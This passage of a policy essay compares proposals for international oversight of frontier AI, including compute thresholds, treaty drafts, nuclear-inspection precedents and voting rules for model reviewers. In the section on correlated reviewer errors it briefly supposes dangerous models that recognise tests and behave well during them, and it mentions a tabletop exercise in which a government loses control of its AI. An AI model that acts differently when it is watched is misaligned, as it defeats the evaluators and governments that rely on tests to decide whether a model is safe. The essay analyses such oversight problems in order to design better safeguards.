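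Audits of states are also slow and indirect. The IMO aims to audit each member at least every seven years. At the recent growth rate, the training compute of frontier models would rise nearly a hundred-thousandfold in that time. Audits are indirect because they assess a regulator's competence, and a competent regulator can still make a terrible decision. The United States would almost certainly have passed an audit of its aviation oversight in 2017, the year the FAA certified the 737 MAX.

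### National institutes that accept each other's verdicts

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, would give the international system a more direct role in evaluating models. National AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold and decide how to count the compute. They or other public bodies would then test every model above the threshold at intervals during development, with grey-box or white-box access, and could also demand a safety case.

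Accredited private firms could audit the rest of the company. Security auditors would check how well it protects its weights, and governance auditors would examine its risk management procedures and its safety culture, meaning whether staff put safety first. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assesses safety culture at nuclear plants by reading procedures and interviewing employees. Scholefield and colleagues follow Stein and colleagues in giving the security and governance audits to private firms.

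Institutes would have to recognise each other's results, because each might get deep access only to models developed at home. A Chinese institute would then test Chinese models, and the American government would have to accept its verdict. Mutual recognition works worst for this kind of evidence. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could reduce mistrust between governments by inspecting data centres and developers, both routinely and when one state suspects another.

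The treaty is also vague about whose signature is required. One passage gives the international network of institutes authority to pause development, while another gives states final responsibility for enforcing a pause. It isn't clear whether one institute's objection would be enough to trigger one.

The burden of proof also has a gap. Institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but states must pause development if the institutes determine that it does. If an institute can't tell, the first standard isn't met, but the requirement to pause isn't triggered either. At a compute gate, the limit would have to stay where it is in that case.

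This treaty is stricter in one respect than the IAIO, which covers only civilian AI. The treaty would ideally apply to military models too, and it does not exempt an international laboratory.

### A supervisor above the regulators

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants national institutes to issue licences instead of advising. Developers would need a licence to train a model above 10^25 FLOP. Data centres would need one above 10^17 operations a second, which is only about a hundred H100 chips at their rated speed. Companies that build on a licensed model would need a third kind of licence, approved automatically unless they make the model significantly more capable. A safety board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

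A data centre that small is easy to hide, so a regulator would have to follow chip sales rather than look for buildings.

The plan also bans AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, so developers would eventually reach a limit that no certification could lift. It also bans AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, which would outlaw much of the work METR assessed at Anthropic in October 2026.

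*Taking control*, which Miotti and Wasil wrote while at ControlAI, adds an international body, MAGIC. The paper sets a "danger threshold" and a higher "moratorium threshold". Between the two, a company may train a model only if it convinces a national regulator that the risk of human extinction is acceptably low. MAGIC decides what risk is acceptable and certifies the national regulators that apply this standard.

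The company must provide positive evidence of safety, and government inspectors verify it. One example Miotti and Wasil suggest is showing that it would cost more than $100,000 to get past a model's safeguards. Two of the models FAR.AI tested in July 2026 fell far short of that standard. Other examples, such as showing that the company understands how its model reaches conclusions, are even harder to provide, and Miotti and Wasil acknowledge that experts don't yet know how to demonstrate safety in this sense.

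MAGIC would be a better-informed supervisor than the IAIO because it would employ leading researchers who work on the same kind of model. They could check whether a national regulator's reasoning made sense and rerun a few of its tests. An audit of only statutes and staffing would miss a regulator that had good procedures but bad judgement.

### One laboratory above the ceiling

MAGIC would be the only developer above the moratorium threshold. Its scientists would come from all signatory countries, hold security clearances, and work in closed facilities on an isolated network. It would also maintain a "kill switch", a system for quickly halting training runs and withdrawing models elsewhere, and governments would practise using it. One suggested drill is to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

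*Taking control* put the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP in 2023, the same level as in MIRI's draft agreement. Under that ceiling, only MAGIC could train frontier models today. If the ceiling were 10^26 FLOP, companies could keep training models below it, and only MAGIC could train the first 10^27 FLOP model.

This would remove two problems that every lighter plan has. Companies would no longer race each other to the next step, and governments would not have to trust a foreign certificate, because their own scientists would be on site.

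MAGIC would also bring back self-certification. It may build a more powerful system once its researchers and world leaders have compelling evidence that they can do it safely. The researchers who want to build the system would produce that evidence, and no independent body would review it. MAGIC would also set the ceiling, and so decide how much of the field it has to itself. Political leaders could refuse, but they would rely on MAGIC's own account of the risks, much as a company's board relies on its staff.

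Other plans for an international laboratory limit it more. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Tolga Bilge in which a joint laboratory takes over above 10^23 FLOP, but nobody may go beyond 2.5×10^25. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would treat an international laboratory like any other developer. That seems the sounder rule, because the laboratory would have to convince somebody else before it passed a gate.

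### How nuclear inspectors use a state's own accounts

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) contrasts auditing states with a more intrusive model in which international inspectors find and visit large data centres, partly as the IAEA does with nuclear sites. The IAEA is the obvious precedent for an international body that relies on national ones but checks what they report.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. Under the standard agreement, every state must run its own accounting system. Plant operators record what they hold, a national authority reports the totals to the IAEA, and the IAEA verifies them with its own measurements. Inspectors compare the operators' records with the national reports, count and weigh items, and take samples. They leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone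 has moved material between visits.

In the basic calculation, inspectors take the last measured stock of a material such as plutonium, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is there now. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb.

The IAEA uses the national accounts but draws its own conclusion. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how a staff team works out the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon and how long each would take. The shortest routes, and those with the most sensitive material, get the most inspections. The team consults the national authority about the plan and agrees on practical arrangements in advance, but senior IAEA managers approve the plan.

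The IAEA's conclusions vary in strength. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. According to a 2026 statement published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, 75 states still have the stronger conclusion and 63 are awaiting it. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion for 13 states with an outdated agreement that gives inspectors too few rights. An international reviewer at a compute gate would also need to be free to report that it can't reach a conclusion.

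In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* reports that the agency has about 2,500 staff, including 350 inspectors, and a budget of €384 million, which also pays for work on nuclear power, medicine and farming. A national gate authority might need 240 testers for five models, which is more than two-thirds of the number of IAEA inspectors.

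### Neighbours who inspect each other

The IAEA shares its work with two regional inspectorates. One of them, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), dates from 1958 and lets the European Commission inspect civilian nuclear plants directly. Operators report to the Commission, and the latest rules apply in every member state without national legislation (IEU Monitoring, 2025). The system covers civilian material even in France, which has nuclear weapons, but it doesn't cover the French weapons programme.

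Many of these plants are also under IAEA safeguards (Council of the EU, 2025). To avoid duplicating work, the two inspectorates agreed in 1992 to share equipment and, where possible, have one person do each job. The IAEA must still be able to reach its own conclusion.

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) is a closer match for two rivals. Brazil and Argentina had competing nuclear programmes, some of them secret, and created ABACC in 1991 to reassure each other. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants.

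ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) shows how small such a body can be. The secretariat has twelve members, six from each country, plus eleven support staff. Its two top officials swap jobs every year. The 100 inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries, and ABACC calls them in for particular missions. In 2024 they carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 visits to check the design of plants. For 2025, ABACC reports 119 inspections and 98 inspectors.

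ABACC and the IAEA inspect together and share cameras, measuring equipment and auditing software. ABACC owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in Argentina and Brazil. But it reaches its own conclusions, and for 2024 it found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement.

The rivalry between Brazil and Argentina reduces the usual risk of drawing inspectors from the industry they inspect, because a Brazilian engineer has little reason to cover for an Argentine plant. The two governments could still agree to go easy on each other, but the IAEA's presence makes that harder.

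A body of this kind for the United States and China could start with staff who already know how data centres work, and only the two governments would have to sign the agreement. But an engineer from DeepSeek who inspected an OpenAI data centre could take home very valuable ideas, so each government would probably insist that inspectors come from national laboratories rather than AI companies, and let them examine only chips, power and records of use.

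ABACC also faced easier politics. When Argentina and Brazil created it, both had returned to civilian rule, their relations were already improving, and neither had nuclear weapons to give up.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, but no instrument measures whether an AI model is safe. Even for plutonium, a 1% measurement error at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year is 80 kg, ten times the amount the IAEA considers significant.

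Computing power is the part of a gate that most resembles nuclear material. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips can do about 1.3×10^27 FLOP a year. One declared training run of 10^26 FLOP would account for only 8% of that, and inspectors would want records for the other 92%. A 1% error in those records could hide a run of 1.3×10^25 FLOP, which is large enough to need a licence under ControlAI's plan. Hiding a second run of 10^26 FLOP would take an error of about 8%.

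An international body could also use the IAEA's method of ranking routes by how long they take. A country with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month, while one with 1,000 would need nearly eight years. Inspectors would have to watch the first country almost continuously but could visit the second once a year. IAEA inspectors can measure plutonium at each visit, but a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that didn't. Compute inspectors would therefore depend on logs, power meters and network taps far more than the IAEA depends on cameras.

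This accounting can't establish whether the next model will be safe. The nearest nuclear equivalent to that judgement is the decision to license a reactor, which states have never given to the IAEA. The IAEA writes safety standards and sends expert reviewers to countries that invite them, but national regulators issue the licences. Even after Chernobyl spread radioactive material across much of Europe, governments agreed to review each other's reports on reactor safety but kept the power to license reactors.

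The other mismatch is political. The great powers support nuclear inspections largely because they keep other countries from getting the bomb, but under a compute gate the great powers would have to accept limits on themselves. The United States and China, which have the strongest frontier AI industries, both have nuclear weapons, and the IAEA has fewer rights in such countries. They accept inspections voluntarily, and the IAEA chooses sites from a list they supply. In the United Kingdom, according to the nuclear regulator ONR, the IAEA chose four facilities at two sites and carried out 37 inspections there in 2024.

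### Too few experts, too slow

Critics of an international body expect it to lack people who understand frontier models. It would compete for them with the companies and with national institutes that already struggle to hire. Borrowing staff, as ABACC does, is a good solution for inspections but a less convincing one for model testing, which takes far more work. ABACC's fieldwork for all of 2024 took 543 inspector-days, which a team of 48 testers would match in less than twelve days.

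An international laboratory might attract better people than an inspectorate. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument by Akash Wasil and others that joint research could draw technical talent to the institutions overseeing an agreement. Researchers generally prefer building things to checking other people's work. But if the body recruits people by letting them build the largest models, they have a reason to want those models allowed through the gate.

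The case for an international body doing the work itself is stronger for small countries. Many could never afford their own testers, and under Trager and colleagues' plan they could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies. This would save them money and give them more credibility. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA, compared its inspections to lift inspections, which people trust more when the inspector doesn't own the building.

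Speed is a more complicated objection. Negotiation can take too long. *Taking control* expressed the hope that most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the British AI summit of November 2023, and three years later nobody has signed one. But ABACC shows that two willing governments can move faster. Its founding agreement came into force five months after they signed it, and inspections began the next year. The four-way agreement that brought in the IAEA didn't come into force until 1994.

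Once a gate exists, slow review is a drawback but not dangerous in itself, because the limit stays in place until somebody signs off. The danger is that an impatient government withdraws from the agreement, or suspects that its rival is using the delay to catch up in secret. Leaving emergencies to national regulators would help, since they can act against a company the same day. An international body that only reviewed evidence and checked compute would have fewer tasks that could fall behind than one that ran every test.

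Staff and deadlines don't help if inspectors can't get in. The IAEA stopped all field inspections in Iran in February 2026 because of the war there. In June its director general told the board that inspectors had since made one routine visit, to the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026). A board text describes nearly a year without access to Iran's declared enriched uranium as a matter of compliance and proliferation concern (IAEA, 2026). If inspectors enforcing a compute gate lost access for a year, a developer with 100,000 chips could train a dozen models of 10^26 FLOP each in that time.

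### Secrets

An international body could spread the technology it is meant to control. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets, and that countries with weaker AI industries might use an AI body the same way. The risk is small in the IAIO, because national regulators deal with the companies and the international auditors mostly see laws and procedures.

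Inspectors can sometimes verify a site without seeing everything. In 2004 Brazil refused to let the IAEA see its uranium-enrichment centrifuges, saying their design was a commercial secret. The two sides agreed on a way to check the uranium going in and out while the centrifuges stayed mostly hidden. A sealed computer that runs agreed tests on a model's weights without revealing them would apply the same idea.

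The problem is hardest for MAGIC, because its scientists would learn how to build the most capable models in the world and some would eventually go home. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a joint British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. Closed buildings and an isolated network would make it harder to steal MAGIC's weights, but scientists who left would still take their knowledge with them. Governments would have to choose between sharing that knowledge with their rivals and racing them for it.

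### Large states and concentrated power

An international body could end up serving its strongest members. Trager and colleagues accept some of this to get powerful states to join. They list weighted voting, permanent seats and decisions by consensus as ways to give those states more say. The IAEA's board gives ten seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the IAIO could similarly reserve places for the leading AI states.

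A vote by a board of governments would be a reasonable way to write standards but a poor way to review a particular model, because the American and Chinese members would be voting on their own companies' products. A director with a fixed term and a permanent technical staff could prepare the assessment and publish it before the board met. Governments could still reject it, but other countries would know they had. Staff from countries without a frontier developer would have less to gain from either verdict, though their governments might depend on American chips or Chinese investment.

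Keeping rivals out of an international body makes agreement easier but defeats much of its purpose. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together with companies, and leaves agreements with adversaries until last. This might reduce competition between American companies, but the Chinese government would see the joint project as a stronger opponent and would have no reason to accept its certificates.

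The most serious objection to MAGIC is that whoever controlled it could control everyone else. It alone would have models above the ceiling, and it could set the ceiling and turn off other people's systems. Miotti and Wasil reply that a few private companies already make decisions that could affect everyone, and that an institution answerable to many governments would be more democratic. That is a fair criticism of the companies, but they compete with each other and answer to courts, and outsiders can compare their models. There would be no equivalent models to compare with MAGIC's, and a faction or government that captured it would have no rival of equal power.

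Its founders could divide these powers. A separate agency would set the ceiling and control the switch, and the national institutes of several rival states would test the laboratory's models before each increase in compute. The laboratory would then have to pass the same gate as any company, and states would still need to agree on who could certify it.

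## Who has the last word when evaluators disagree?

Even if rival states agree on who will test a model, their testers may disagree about how dangerous it is. *AI 2040: Plan A*, one of the most detailed plans for slowing AI down, imagines such a case and leaves the decision to two presidents. The forecasting group AI Futures Project published this scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at practically everything) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

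Planned Obsolescence's blog post *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI. But in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo explains that each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what was going on. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough, but Kokotajlo doesn't trust the auditors.

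In the scenario's version of 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which lets a model keep learning after release. This could be very lucrative, but safety cases depend on tests before release, and those tests could become worthless if the model later picks up new skills. China's regulators see no problem, while American regulators and outside risk assessors want a ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi Jinping finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In the scenario, practices are generally banned when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider them unsafe.

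### Half a deal?

The LessWrong essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disputes. The plan would let each side destroy the other's newer data centres, but a side that did so would lose its own. Before accepting that, a government would want to know what happens when the two sides disagree. Agreements normally narrow the range of possible outcomes, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do, whereas Plan A mostly makes the bargaining better informed. The essay also argues that the omission is probably not an oversight, because a tie-break that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

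One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and still thought its choice was best. It would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one, but the author said the plan would improve on the status quo even without one. That may be true, but the critic answered that governments might refuse to sign without a procedure. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are on their way, whereas the warning about AI would come from a panel of experts "notorious for disagreeing among themselves".

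The plan's defenders rely heavily on openness. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* points out that the evidence behind a ban would be public, so anyone could check the regulators' work. That would make bad decisions easier to spot, but somebody still has to judge whether a safety case is sound. Plan A's own appendix on failures includes regulators who defer too much to companies and leaders who underestimate risks because they want to succeed. In the continual learning example, both governments have the same evidence but reach opposite conclusions.

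Kokotajlo's team has also run about ten tabletop exercises in which players begin with an informal US-China understanding similar to Plan A. These went better on average than exercises without one. In roughly two of them, however, the players limited computing power without requiring open research and made little progress on safety. A new administration then removed the limits and lost control of its AI. A game is weak evidence about real governments, but a new president could plausibly undo a promise between two leaders.

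### Two versions of MIRI's treaty

MIRI has written the kind of rules that Plan A leaves out, in two very different versions. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The other is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both ban training above 10^24 FLOP and create a technical staff, led by a director-general, under an executive council of states.

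| | Scher and colleagues | *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The US and China at first | The UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states |
| Changing the limit | Either member can block it | Majority of members voting |
| Emergency change by the director-general | Lasts 30 days, then needs both members | Lasts 30 days, then needs a majority |
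| Exempting one project from the limit | The technical staff decide, but either member can veto | Two-thirds of the council |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site | Goes ahead if the staff don't respond within 30 days |

Both versions include a procedure for raising the limit, though neither is a timetable for doing so. The technical staff test models trained within the limit and use the results to propose changes, which the council can accept or reject. The states would presumably follow this procedure to open a gate from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP.

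The fifteen-member council could raise the limit too easily. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to raise it over the objections of both the United States and China. Neither country seems likely to sign. Oddly, this version also makes it easier to raise the limit for everyone than to exempt a single project, which takes two-thirds of the council. States would struggle to fix the problem later, because under *Article XIV* of this version, a change to the voting rules needs either every party's acceptance or a recommendation from the council that no party rejects within 90 days.

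The two-member council has the opposite problem. Each government can keep the gate shut, but each can also stop the limit from being lowered. If the director-general discovered a danger and cut the limit tenfold, the cut would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The text isn't quite consistent about other changes. In one article the staff propose them to the council, and in another the staff may make them unless a member objects. Under the second reading, a government that overlooked a change would in effect approve it.

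Scher and colleagues also require both members to approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The United States could therefore refuse an inspection in Nevada and China one in Inner Mongolia. They modelled the idea on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The convention's rule is better, although no state requested such an inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century.

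If talks fail, the two-member draft allows any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project to take "protective actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes. The council reviews them afterwards. To make such actions less likely, a state accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires. But their draft at least sets out steps to take first, while the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues leaves it unclear whether one institute's objection is enough to pause development.

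### How often would each voting rule be wrong?

A simple calculation shows how much the voting rule matters. Its error rates are illustrative because nobody has measured them for reviewers at a compute gate.

Suppose three reviewers examine every model. Each wrongly passes 10% of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that fail |
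|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 90% chance of catching a dangerous model. If one approval is enough, the model is blocked only when all three catch it, which happens 72.9% of the time (0.9³), so three reviewers are worse than one. A developer that can take a refused model to another evaluator is in effect using this rule. If all three must approve, a dangerous model passes only when all three err, which happens 0.1% of the time (0.1³). If two of the three must approve, it passes when at least two err, which happens 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

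Whether to require unanimous approval depends on how much worse it is to pass a dangerous model than to block a safe one. Compared with a two-of-three rule, unanimity lowers the share of dangerous models that pass by 2.7 percentage points and raises the share of safe models that are blocked by 24.3 points. If dangerous and safe models are equally common, unanimity is worth requiring when a wrong pass is at least nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. If only one model in ten is dangerous, a wrong pass must be at least 81 times as bad.

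A six-month delay for a developer with 100,000 idle H100 chips costs nearly $900 million at $2 per chip-hour. Eighty-one times that is about $70 billion, far less than a serious pandemic would cost. The full cost of delay would be higher, because other developers might have to wait too and the public would get useful products later. On these figures, unanimity is the better rule for catastrophic risks, even though it would block more than a quarter of safe models.

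### When all three make the same mistake

This result depends on reviewers erring independently. Suppose that 5% of dangerous models fool all three, perhaps because they recognise the tests and behave well during them. Each reviewer still errs 10% of the time overall, so each must err about 5.3% of the time on the remaining 95%. All three then wrongly approve a dangerous model about 5.0% of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³), fifty times as often as before.

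Unanimity has also lost most of its advantage. A two-of-three rule would pass 5.8% of dangerous models, hardly more than unanimity does, and would block far fewer safe ones if wrong refusals are still independent. Under unanimity, adding a fourth reviewer with the same weakness would still let through about 5.0% of dangerous models and would raise the share of safe models blocked to 34.4%.

It would be much better to replace one of the three with a reviewer who works differently. If the new reviewer also errs 10% of the time but doesn't share the others' weakness, requiring unanimity would pass only 0.5% of dangerous models and block no more safe ones than before. Differences in method matter at least as much as which countries are represented, which is what states tend to focus on. One reviewer might train the model to bring out hidden skills, another might study its training data and internal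 use, and a third might attack its safeguards.

The reviewers should still come from different institutions, because three teams with different methods but one employer could all face the same pressure to approve. States could use blind tests with planted skills to find out how much the reviewers' mistakes overlap. If each reviewer independently missed 10% of the skills, all three would miss about one skill in a thousand. If they all missed the same five in a test of 100, that would be strong evidence of a shared weakness.

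### Reviewers who want a particular answer

So far this section has assumed that the reviewers are honest. But a government with fewer chips than its rival may want a low compute limit even if the models are safe, because the limit stops the rival from using its larger supply. A government whose leading company is waiting at the gate has a motive to raise the limit. The next table shows what happens if one of the three reviewers ignores the evidence and the other two each make independent mistakes 10% of the time.

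| Third reviewer | Two approvals needed: dangerous models that pass / safe models that fail | Three approvals needed: dangerous models that pass / safe models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Always approves | 19% / 1% | 1% / 19% |
| Always refuses | 1% / 19% | 0% / 100% |

A two-of-three rule copes fairly well with a reviewer who always refuses but badly with one who always approves. Unanimity limits the damage from a reviewer who always approves, but one who always refuses can keep the gate closed permanently. At the first few gates, constant refusal seems less dangerous than constant approval. However, a government that blocks everything will eventually drive the others out of the agreement, so unanimity needs some protection against obstruction.

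Unanimity also fails if all the voters want the same thing. Under the two-member draft, the United States and China might both have companies eager to train larger models, and no other country would have a vote. The council can choose whether to invite other states to join its debates. In one of Kokotajlo's exercises, the US president became a dictator and agreed with Xi to divide the world between them. Even without such an extreme deal, two governments could impose risks on everyone else.

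The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If its members can't agree by consensus on tighter limits for chemicals it already controls, a two-thirds vote can impose the limits on all of them, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. A compute gate could use a similar rule, requiring approval from the United States, China, and a majority of states without a frontier developer. Those states could then block a deal between the United States and China, though their dependence on American or Chinese trade might make them reluctant to do so.

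### Refusal by default, with reasons

A missed deadline should not open a gate, whether national or international. The book-site draft treats the agency's silence as approval for training runs below the level it bans, although the agency can extend its review as often as it likes. Approval by silence might be acceptable for small models, but it would be a bad rule for raising the limit.

Even a formal presumption against going ahead can break down under pressure. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets recommended against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and the company's managers then overruled the engineers. One engineer later testified that the engineers had found themselves having to prove the launch was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart the next morning,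 killing its crew of seven.

The commission that investigated the accident found that the senior officials who approved the launch hadn't known about the engineers' objections. At a compute gate, the people who sign should therefore receive each reviewer's written opinion directly, including any dissent within the reviewer's team, and not just a summary by the majority.

Refusal by default makes obstruction easy, because a hostile government can keep the gate shut by doing nothing. A deadline could help if missing it had consequences other than opening the gate. For example, a reviewer that gave no answer after six months could lose its place to a substitute that the states had chosen in advance. A reviewer that refused would have to name the danger, provide its evidence and say what test result would change its decision. A government acting in bad faith could still invent a reason, but it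 would have to be one that others could check. If the developer then met the stated condition and the reviewer refused again on new grounds, other states would have good reason to suspect the reviewer's motives.

### Can a neutral panel settle the facts?

Some disagreements have a factual answer. If only one of two institutes finds a dangerous skill, the other can repeat the test that found it. If neither finds one but they disagree about whether they tried hard enough, a neutral panel could set a further test and a budget for it.

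India and Pakistan are nuclear-armed rivals, but they have accepted a neutral expert's judgement on something important to both. Their 1960 treaty on the Indus rivers lets an independent engineer decide technical questions, and the World Bank appoints the engineer if the two governments can't agree on one. In 2005 Pakistan objected to the design of India's Baglihar dam. Two years later Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, accepted some of the objections and rejected others in a binding decision.

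They later disagreed about what counted as a technical question. In 2016 India asked for a neutral expert to examine two other dams, while Pakistan wanted a court of arbitration. The World Bank paused both processes, then let both go ahead in 2022. In April 2025 India suspended its participation in the treaty after an attack in Kashmir. A neutral panel for AI could run into the same trouble, because whether a model completed a task is a technical question, but whether the remaining risk is acceptable is not.

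Voting on the facts separately from the decision would therefore help. The panel would establish what the model did and how thorough the tests were, and the governments would then decide whether to raise the limit. A government that overruled the panel would be openly accepting a known risk.

The states should not simply add up the votes on the facts. Suppose three reviewers consider three possible dangers, and each concludes that a different one is real.

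| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Hacking | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Loss of control | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Should the gate open? | No | No | No | No |

If the council votes on each of the three dangers separately and opens the gate when a majority clears the model of each one, the model passes even though every reviewer thinks it should fail. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because the same thing can happen when several judges vote on the separate parts of a case. Requiring all three reviewers to clear the model of each danger would avoid it. Alternatively, the council could use the votes on each danger to identify what needs more testing, then ask each reviewer for an overall verdict.

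### Appeals

A developer or government that loses should be able to appeal, since even honest reviewers would block many safe models if approval had to be unanimous. The book-site draft allows appeals against excessive delay, but they go to the agency's own director or the council. An appendix to Plan A suggests that courts could step in when a regulator does a bad job. Krier responded that this reinvents judicial review. But an American court could not correct a Chinese regulator.

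An international appeal body would need protection from the states it judges. The World Trade Organization, the LessWrong essay's example of a proper procedure, lacked this protection. A ruling by one of its dispute panels takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, but the losing side can appeal first. The United States blocked new appointments to the appeal body until, in December 2019, it had too few judges to hear a case. Since then, a losing government has been able to stop a ruling by appealing to a body that can't hear the case. To prevent this, the judges of a compute gate's appeal body could stay in office until their successors take office.

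The limit should remain in place during an appeal, and the appeal should require new evidence or a clear error in the first review. Otherwise a developer could keep resubmitting the same model until it passed by chance. Under a two-of-three rule with independent errors, a dangerous model has a 2.8% chance of passing each review. Over ten fresh reviews, its chance of passing at least once would be about 25%.

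### Closing a gate again

An approval can turn out to be wrong months later, when somebody discovers a skill that every reviewer missed. The states could immediately lower the limit for new training runs, but they couldn't undo the training of existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which takes more intrusive measures. The original approval should therefore require developers to keep a record of every copy of the weights and to be able to shut the model down.

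Closing a gate should also be easier than opening it. A single reviewer with written evidence of a new danger could suspend larger training runs for 30 days, while the states would need to agree unanimously to let them resume. This reverses the rule in the two-member draft, where an emergency cut expires unless both governments support it. A rival could abuse this power, so the states could limit each reviewer to one suspension a year unless the neutral panel found the evidence credible.

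The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a rule of this type. If any participant formally complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends on the Council could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back the following month. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, arguing that the European countries had broken the deal themselves and so had no right to use the procedure. If a compute gate worked the same way, its rules would need to specify in advance who decides whether a complaint is valid, and that body could not include the state making the complaint or the state whose model is in dispute.
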